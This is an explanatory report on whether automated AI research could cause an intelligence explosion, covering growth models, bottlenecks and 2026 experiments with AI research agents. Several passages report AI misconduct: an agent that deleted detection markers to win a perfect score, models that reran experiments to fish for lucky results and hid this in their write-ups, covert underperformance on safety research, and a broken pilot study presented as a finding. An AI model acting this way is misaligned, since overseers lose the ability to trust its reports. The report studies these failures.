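Most recent work on this question starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how technology grows, as Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, recounts. Write $S$ for software efficiency, meaning how much useful AI work a given set of chips can do, and $R$ for research effort. Then

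$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}S^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, because people duplicate each other's work, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as many researchers. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the rate at which the same researchers improve it.

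With human researchers, steady progress therefore takes a growing workforce. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that this has been true in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. Ba's doctoral supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, is one of the paper's many coauthors.

If AI does all the research, better software also enlarges the workforce. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. An AI model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day. That works out to about 20 million AI researchers, although the estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes expert-level AI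 that costs no more to run than today's.

So on fixed hardware $R$ rises in proportion to $S$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} \propto S^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Economists usually compare $\lambda$ and $\beta$ using the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, the returns to research effort. Growth accelerates when $r$ is above 1, because the growing workforce more than makes up for the harder ideas, and fades when $r$ is below 1.

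If $\beta = 1$ and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, each later doubling takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | About 3.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 months | 18.2 months | About 30 years |

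Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, which means an upheaval within a few years at 1.5 but gradual progress over a generation at 0.7. Software keeps improving even at 0.7, so a company could run such a loop for years and profit from it, and most people would say the loop had gone live.

When $r$ is 1.5, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into 41 months. Ord doubts anyone in the field believes this would happen. Software will eventually reach physical limits, and $r$ must fall below 1 before then.

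The value of $r$ alone also doesn't determine the pace. An $r$ of 1.5 with $\beta = 1$ requires $\lambda = 1.5$, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace. Many economists rule that out. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 2/3$, $r$ is still 1.5, but successive doublings take 12, 9.5 and 7.6 months.

### What researchers have estimated

No company has yet handed all its research to AI, so researchers can't observe $r$ directly and have to estimate it from past growth. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Measured in logarithms, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an estimate of 1.07 for $r$.

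An influential case for a high value came from Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, who argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns even without additional chips. Estimates for particular fields include those of Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Ege Erdil and two colleagues had estimated $r$ for computer chess in 2024. Tadepalli's comparison of the results gives these figures:

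| Estimate | Basis | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Efficiency doubling times against growth in research inputs | None listed | 1–4 |

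Most of the central estimates are above 1, which is some evidence for acceleration. But four of the five ranges around them span 1, all except the one for language models, the most relevant field. Ho and Whitfill called the evidence suggestive but highly uncertain.

The data are rough. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field. If they drew the field's boundary in the wrong place, they could have overestimated or underestimated how fast research effort grew.

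A more serious problem is that compute was growing very fast throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from chips. Some software improvements help only at large scale. Tadepalli describes work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old network designs with and without individual innovations. They accounted for an efficiency gain of about 6,930 times between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a gain of only about 2.6 times that was independent of scale. On that figure alone, $r$ would be about 0.1. This is the pessimistic extreme, since a company that stopped buying chips today would still be working at a very large scale.

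The estimates may also be too low. Most cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and leave out later training and better tools. They also treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, when one could be worth more than that.

Chan and colleagues worked out what values like Ho and Whitfill's would mean after full automation. They averaged the central estimates to get $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, and assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as today. Davidson and Houlden were more cautious about how far such an acceleration would go. They gave about a 60% chance that it would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would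 fit in more than ten.

### More AI workers or better ones

The growth model treats research effort as a single quantity. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Few people would believe that, and it is no more plausible that enough mediocre AI agents would outdo him.

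Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the work that still needs people limits the overall pace, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

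Estimated returns seem to be well above the required 1 for capability, at 3.45, but only just above it for efficiency, at the 1.07 in the table. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this does not mean a 49% chance of an explosion, because the inputs came from noisy historical data. The more useful result is that uncertainty about one input, the rate at which AI becomes more efficient, accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

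Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain acceleration while people still do part of the research. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and calculated that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers at Anthropic had reported a fourfold gain from using AI, which Cunningham and colleagues think is too high. Even that figure works out to about 9% per point.

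That answer is uncertain because it assumes returns to research of exactly 1. With Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.89 for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the same 9% would exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising.

### Experiments need chips as well as ideas

Twenty million AI researchers would have a lot of ideas but only a fixed number of chips to test them on. If research needs experiments and thinking in fairly strict proportion, most of the new researchers would be waiting for chips.

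In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, a company short of chips can make up for it with more thought, such as better-designed experiments. Below 1, the company's chips cap its research effort, however much thought it adds. In that case, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that growth accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion.

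Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They looked at how compute per employee changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 as researchers became more expensive relative to compute. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that labour can readily replace chips.

Whitfill and Wu then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, because frontier models had grown enormously over those years and useful experiments might have had to grow with them. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing. The two estimates differ because raw compute became much cheaper over the decade, while a single near-frontier experiment became more expensive.

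Neither result deserves much confidence. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. They acknowledge that if the ratio changed a lot, the estimate based on frontier experiments could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with about 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may not count the same things, but outsiders know very little about how the labs use their chips.

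Better algorithms reduce the compute a given experiment needs, and Eth and Davidson point out that they have done so in the past. This is one reply to the bottleneck objection, but better algorithms also improve the frontier model by the same proportion. Suppose a company has enough research chips for ten experiments, each as large as its biggest training run. An algorithm that doubles the value of every chip makes those experiments more informative, but it also makes the frontier model better, so the company can still run only ten experiments at the new frontier.

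A better reply is that researchers may not need to experiment near frontier scale. If a test at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicts the full-scale result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed shortcut like this doesn't remove the bottleneck, but one that keeps improving as AI improves could.

Kingma and Ba tested Adam on networks that were tiny by today's standards, and it later worked on vastly larger ones. But the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, gives large gains at high compute and relatively small ones at low compute, so a loop that ran only small tests might have rejected it.

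A company can also buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the model by letting higher economic output pay for further research. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to explosive growth within six years. That process is much too slow to decide whether a twelve-month forecast comes true.

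Training time also limits the loop. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, so a company that trained every model from scratch, one after another, could fit at most four generations into Ba's twelve months. Ord argues that economists have neglected this "generation time". Progress could be extremely fast, but growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time for each trip around the loop approaches zero, however large the gain from each trip. In the example with $r = 1.5$, the fifth doubling takes three months and the sixth about two, which is shorter than a training run. Companies could get around this for a while by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and more efficient training would shorten the runs.

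### Lossy self-improvement

Within about six weeks of Ba's post, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert made a less mathematical case against runaway growth in *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects. He accepted that AI models would become central to their own development and that "socially destabilizing changes" were coming within a few years. But he expected progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, because friction would use up much of the loop's gains. He wrote that the more agents and compute a company puts into a problem, the more loss and repetition it gets.

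Part of that friction comes from complexity. Rosa Del Mar's *Lossy-Self-Improvement Vs Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a summary of the post, gives the example of post-training, the training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Post-training a leading general model is extremely complicated. Automation can lower a single number, such as a model's error on test data, but that often doesn't help users.

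Lambert's objection fits the growth model quite well. Repeated work means a low $\lambda$, and a system that gets harder to improve as it gets more complicated means a high $\beta$, so he is in effect predicting that $r$ is below 1. The growth model doesn't capture his separate point about single numbers, because it treats any gain in $S$ as real. A loop could raise its own score quickly while producing models that were hardly better at research.

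The meaning of a linear trend depends on what is being measured. If software efficiency itself grew linearly, its growth rate would halve with every doubling of efficiency. With $\beta = 1$, that would mean extra AI researchers contribute nothing, which seems too pessimistic. But scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by roughly equal steps each time effective compute multiplies by the same factor. Steady exponential growth in efficiency therefore produces a straight line on that index, so a linear trend there would not be evidence that the loop was fading.

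### What "100x productivity" would take

Ba's post also looked forward to "100x productivity". Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s to show the limits of faster computers, gives a simple test of that number. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If a research project takes 100 days and AI makes 90 days of the work 100 times faster, those 90 days shrink to 0.9. The other ten days, perhaps spent waiting for a training run or arguing about the results, don't change, so the project takes 10.9 days, which is about 9 times faster. If AI speeds up 99 of the 100 days, the project takes just under two days, which is about 50 times faster. To reach 100 times, AI would have to speed up every part of the work, or do 99% of it in no time.

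Someone who sees AI do nine tenths of a job a hundred times faster can honestly report an astonishing change, even though the whole job speeds up only ninefold.

Amdahl's law may be too strict for research because it assumes that every project needs the same mix of work. Researchers can change the mix, for example by running many more small tests and holding fewer meetings about large ones. Tadepalli's model allows for this. With 90% of tasks automated and unlimited AI labour, it caps research effort at about 370 times the human level if the elasticity between tasks is 0.61, Tadepalli's preferred value. If the elasticity is zero, the cap is 10 times, the same as under Amdahl's law. The 0.61 comes from a general model of AI and the economy, and Tadepalli treats anything from 0 to 0.83 as possible. A hundredfold gain is therefore conceivable while people still do a tenth of the tasks, but it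 depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured well.

Even a true hundredfold increase in research effort would not necessarily make AI progress a hundred times faster. A hundred agents can work on a hundred projects at once without finishing any of them sooner, and some of those projects will overlap. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a hundredfold increase in effort makes progress ten times faster. If $r$ is below 1, the pace slows from there as the easier ideas run out.

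### Conditions without a date

The models are most useful for working out which facts would decide the question. For an intelligence explosion, AI must not only design better AI, but the returns to research must also be above 1, and either thought must be able to replace experiments or experiments must keep getting cheaper relative to the frontier.

Frontier labs could estimate several of these numbers more precisely. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. The labs could also publish how they divide their spending among staff, experiments and running AI models for research.

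None of this would show when a loop will start, which is what Ba forecast. A loop can start and then fade, and $r$ can be well above 1 before anyone has automated the research. Whether his forecast comes true also depends on what he meant by recursive self-improvement. *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists Musk among those who use the term for any feedback from AI to AI development, while Lambert reserves it for faster-than-exponential growth. If Ba used the term the way his employer Musk did, his forecast could come true whatever the value of $r$.

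On most of the stronger readings of Ba's forecast, twelve months is short even under favourable assumptions. Suppose a company had fully automated its AI research on the day Ba posted, with no bottlenecks and with Chan and colleagues' parameter values. By the deadline in February 2027, its software would be improving about 2.7 times as fast as at the start, and the tenfold acceleration would still be five months away. The starting date is an assumption and can't be calculated from the growth model.

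## Experiments: AI systems set to do AI research

The loop in the growth model requires AI that can do research, and in 2026 several groups tested whether it can. They gave AI systems an AI research task, a baseline to beat and a scoring metric. The systems broke records on small training problems and chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, but they failed to rediscover a recent training method, and none did a research group's ordinary work to the standard the group expects of its staff.

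### AutoResearch: a hundred experiments a night

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, released AutoResearch, a short program that sets a coding agent to work on a small language model. The agent starts with working code that trains the model on one chip. It edits the code, for example by changing the network's shape, and trains the model for five minutes. The program then measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the score improves, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version and tries something else.

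Natural 20's *karpathy just built a self improving ai research lab* reports about 100 experiments a night, which is consistent with twelve runs an hour for a little over eight hours. The newsletter also reported that Shopify's chief executive tried the program on the first day and had a 19% improvement by morning, with a smaller model outperforming a larger one he had built by hand. This is one person's result on his own project, so it shows that the loop can produce such a gain but not how often it does.

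Every edit gets the same five minutes and the same measure, and *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* says this makes the decision to keep or discard an edit trustworthy. But luck still affects the scores, because training starts from random values and the same code scores slightly differently each time. Suppose a hundred edits in a row have no effect. If the loop runs each one once and compares it with the best score so far, it will still keep about four of them by luck. The final score will look about two and a half standard deviations better than the original code's average, where one standard deviation is the typical variation between identical runs. Rerunning the winner with new random values, or "seeds", would expose this, but it uses up time that could go to new ideas.

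AutoResearch improves the small model but not the agent, which gains only a record of earlier attempts. A later system, Bilevel Autoresearch, comes closer to recursive self-improvement by adding an outer loop that rewrites the search method.

### Recursive's system and its three records

Recursive, a startup working towards self-improving AI, built a much larger system on the same principle. According to the company's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), the system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment, checks the result and uses what it has learned to choose what to try next.

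One of the system's biggest gains came from giving a small language model a richer memory for the last few words it had read. To test a change like this, an agent writes the code and trains the model for five minutes. The system scores the result, then checks whether the gain exceeds ordinary variation between runs and whether it came from cheating. If the change passes, later experiments can build on it. The system runs many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones.

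In June 2026, Recursive published results on three benchmarks. Two involve training small language models, and the third involves GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations, such as multiplying tables of numbers, on AI chips.

| Task | Measure | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the best small model in five minutes on one chip | Bits per byte of unseen text (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
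| Train a small model to a fixed standard as fast as possible | Seconds | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| Speed up 235 GPU kernels | Closeness to the hardware's estimated limit of 1 | 0.699 | 0.754 |

Both training records improved by about 3%, and the kernels' remaining gap to the limit shrank by 18%. These are modest gains over strong competition. The previous best on the five-minute task came from autoresearch@home, a public project in which several dozen people and hundreds of their agents had been improving Karpathy's setup.

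Before comparing results, Recursive had to remove some minor reward hacks from that project's best solution. A reward hack raises the score without improving what the score is supposed to measure, for example by training a model on the test answers. Since even a public record on a simple benchmark contained a few, a company that left such a loop running unattended could easily overestimate its progress.

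Karpathy's code was already well tuned, so Recursive also started the system from a plain network trained with AdamW, a variant of Ba's Adam. The system lowered the score from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the public project's best. Recursive is careful about what this proves, since the language models doing the work may already have known many of the public techniques. The best solutions combined changes to the network's design, the optimizer, the compiler settings and much else.

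It is uncertain whether any of this would help a frontier lab. A five-minute contest rewards code that makes a model learn quickly at the start, and the best settings for a five-minute run may be poor for a three-month run. Recursive searched on one type of Nvidia chip and then moved the five-minute solution to a newer type, where it still beat the public record. The gain therefore doesn't depend on one chip, but the model was just as small on the new one. The kernel gains seem more likely to transfer, because a faster operation saves time in a run of any length, although Amdahl's law limits the saving to the operation's share of the run.

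All the gains in the table are in what the system produced. Faster kernels could speed up the models that propose the changes, which would be a small recursive step, but Recursive reported benchmark records, not a better version of its own system. Richard Socher (2026), who presented the work in a talk also called *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, distinguished truly self-improving research systems from short AutoResearch-style optimisation runs.

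### Agents that rewrote their own code

An older experiment came closer to recursion. In May 2025, Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, described a coding agent that edits itself. Its name, the Darwin Gödel Machine, refers to an earlier theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so the researchers replaced them with tests.

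Each agent was a language model wrapped in ordinary code that let it read files, edit them and run commands. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive and showed it a record of its failures on programming problems. The agent proposed a change to its own wrapper and wrote the code. The system then tested the new agent on programming problems and added it to the archive if it still worked. Weaker agents stayed in the archive too, because a change that seems useless at first may lead to an improvement several rounds later.

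After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software, compared with 20% for the original agent. On a second programming benchmark, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes included better tools for editing files and producing several solutions, then choosing among them.

These agents also made the improvements, since editing a wrapper is itself a programming job. To check whether that mattered, the researchers ran a version in which the original agent made every change. That version did worse, so some of the gain came from the better agents being better at making changes. This is evidence of recursion, but only in the wrapper. The language model stayed the same throughout, as did the rules for choosing and testing agents. Newer language models have since passed 50% on SWE-bench with much simpler wrappers, so the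 language model turned out to matter more than the wrapper.

The experiment also produced a reward hack. The researchers wanted an agent that would stop claiming to have run tests it hadn't run, and they used special markers in its records to detect such claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

### TasteVal: choosing the next experiment

When a loop runs a hundred five-minute experiments a night, it matters little if most are wasted. But at a frontier lab, one experiment may tie up thousands of chips for days, so the choice of the next experiment matters a great deal. Researchers call this judgement research taste, which covers choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results.

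*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the last two. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a coding agent, the same for everyone, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The model then chooses the next experiment. It has five days in total and can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a common Nvidia data-centre chip.

The eight tasks cover areas such as choosing training data and adapting trained models. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that models can't learn the answers. They recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and gave them the same budget and coding agent. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline, so the baseline is harder to beat than a typical expert's result.

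The main result is a "compute multiplier", which compares how much compute the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed all 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, and a run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can be ten or a hundred times larger on one than on another.

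Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. But the quality of the models' final results, measured against the experts' and ignoring the compute used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

These trends are compatible because progress on a research problem usually slows down as the easy gains run out. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40, gaining 0.1 each time the hours double. A model that scores 0.1 higher at every point reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2. A model that scores 0.2 higher reaches 1.0 after 10 hours, so its multiplier is 4, but its score after 40 hours is only 20% higher than the expert's.

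The multiplier is the more useful number for a company short of chips, because it works like extra compute. Jaffe and Sherburn put it into the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which AI's measured contribution had been too small to sustain acceleration. In a laboratory where AI directs every experiment, the added effect of better taste would be enough to sustain it over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still went to people, the effect would be enough only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call such calculations naive extrapolations, and this one assumes that taste improves as fast on frontier research as on their tasks.

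*TasteVal* also offers some evidence on whether thinking can replace experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, think much longer between experiments. It began writing down numerical predictions beforehand and conditions for stopping a run early. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, while its total cost rose by 53%. The evidence is weak because the confidence interval for that factor, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, or no gain, though the multiplier had also risen with effort at lower settings.

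### What the score makes easier

On every *TasteVal* task, a model can measure its progress within minutes. Frontier researchers often can't, and have to invent their own measure. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore repeated four of the tasks without revealing how they would score the result. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also disadvantages the models, because the experts could see the score when they did the tasks. Still, a clear score probably accounts for a good part of the models' success.

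The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real gain from a lucky one. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. It also tended to pack several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

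Outright cheating was rare. An automated auditor checked each submission, and people confirmed anything it flagged. This process found no reward hacking in the official submissions of the newest models. Jaffe and Sherburn partly credit the careful design of the tasks and prompts, so the result may not hold where a company sets up its experiments in a hurry.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' official submissions by originality. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined known parts. A few altered the structure of a part, but none contained a part that was new to the literature. A search of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs found none either. This is the most discouraging finding for anyone expecting runaway progress.

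But the human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% altered a known part. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, in which case the test can't show whether the models are capable of it. Invention in this strict sense may not be necessary, since even Adam would probably count as only a combination or an alteration under this classification.

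### Asking for a new method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, set a task closer to inventing Adam. They asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to develop a new post-training technique, giving each model 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times the *TasteVal* budget, but no internet access. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes.

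Neither Sol's technique nor Fable 5's came close to matching the human method. On a generous assessment, Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%, and that gain apparently came from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique produced no gain.

Both models overstated their results. When they couldn't make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the luckiest. AutoResearch can make the same mistake by accident, but these models' own records showed that they recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", a checkpoint being a saved copy of a model. Fable 5's final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that the company's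 GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had probably seen the published method in training. GPT-6 Astra did best of all, by partly rebuilding the method without crediting it, but still fell short of the original. Making the method work was therefore also hard, even for models that already knew the idea.

Owen and Bye compared the models with only one published method, which is a weak basis for a general conclusion, and that method was a successful one. Most papers don't contain a technique that good, and many human researchers given the same 3,000 hours would presumably have failed too. *TasteVal* handles this better by giving people and models the same task. Owen and Bye do show that a company couldn't have left these models to find new training methods by themselves and trusted the models' reports.

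### Ordinary work at Epoch AI

In October 2026, Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Graders marked the results against Epoch's requirements for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

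In one mistake especially relevant to AI research, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher would have noticed that the experiment was broken, and anyone who trusted the report would have been misled.

In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six reached the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of general capability. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work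 by people, a serious weakness in a system meant to judge its own improvements.

AI can still move quickly from helping people with a task to replacing them at it. Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Hong and colleagues wrote that Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

### How a model can beat the experts and fail at the job

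A model can choose experiments more efficiently than the best of several experts, yet no model can satisfy an employer, partly because the tests are scored differently. *TasteVal* averages results across tasks, so a model can do very well on a few, do poorly on others and still come out ahead. Epoch's standard requires the model to get everything right. If a report has ten requirements and the model meets eight, it scores 80% but still falls short of the standard, because somebody has to find and fix the other two.

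Feedback probably matters more. In *TasteVal*, a bad idea uses some chip time and then gets a bad score, so the model drops it. A model can be wrong quite often and still win if each mistake uses little compute. Epoch's tasks give no such signal. If GPT-6 Astra had made its token mistake in *TasteVal*, the score would probably have exposed it. Nothing exposed it in the open-ended task, so it ended up in the report as a conclusion.

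The tests also cover different parts of the work. *TasteVal* supplies the problem and the coding, while Epoch's tasks include planning a project, deciding what matters and explaining it to readers. Jaffe and Sherburn say they don't measure how well models choose a problem, and models seem to be weaker at that.

Anthropic tested whether models agree with experienced safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Random guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, 60% is not far above that. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models read the literature up to 2025 and propose new research, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but fell far behind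 on concrete approaches. The test is a little unfair to original proposals, because a brilliant idea that nobody else had would count as a miss.

The pattern also appears in political science. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to pick better questions.

These weaknesses fit Zitong Yang's account, in which people in mid-2026 still chose what the AI should improve and checked its work. A company can avoid both jobs for a while by running a loop on a component with a reliable score, such as a GPU kernel. This is the partial closed loop among the four readings of Ba's forecast. Recursive has shown that such loops can beat a crowd of people and agents on small problems, but its published records don't include the recursive step.

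## Observation inside companies: has AI sped up AI development?

Outsiders chose the tasks used in the experiments. The results don't show whether a company is now building better models faster because of AI, and few people outside the company have the data to tell. By early December 2026, public accounts ranged from a doubled pace at Anthropic to no significant change at Google DeepMind.

### What code counts and staff surveys miss

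Companies often report the share of their code that AI writes, because it is easy to count. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines a week by hand, then starts using AI to add 9,000 lines of tests, charts and small tools that nobody would have bothered to write before. AI now writes 90% of the team's code, but the next model may arrive no sooner. Another team also reaches 90% by letting AI write 900 of its usual 1,000 lines, and it finishes its projects in half the time.

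The total amount of code is a little more informative. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used Anthropic's figures for the second quarter of 2026 to estimate how much AI had sped up the company's researchers, though he noted that others at METR disagreed with him. One reader replied that if researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work that every project needs, such as interpreting results, then cutting the coding time to zero would let them finish twice as many projects and so produce twice as much code. A team whose output has risen by much more than that has either sped up the other half of its work too or is writing a lot of code that it used to do without.

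Surveys of the researchers themselves are not much better. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company what the question was and how long people spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's survey results gave little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

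METR had good reason to be suspicious, because in a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people have probably not become much better at judging their own speed.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR could go beyond such figures at Anthropic because the company shared its models' scores, including those of unreleased models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw Anthropic's analyses of the speed-up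 and its forecasts for a future model.

Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during the work or earlier and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not try the unreleased models or ask to. It worked from Anthropic's records and what the staff told it.

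METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose afterward. If the index had been gaining 10 points a year and then gained 19 a year, for example, the speed-up would be 1.9.

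Equal steps on Epoch's index correspond to multiplying effective compute, which is training compute times the efficiency of the methods, by the same factor. If AECI works the same way, doubling the pace would take a company's yearly growth in effective compute from, for example, tenfold to a hundredfold.

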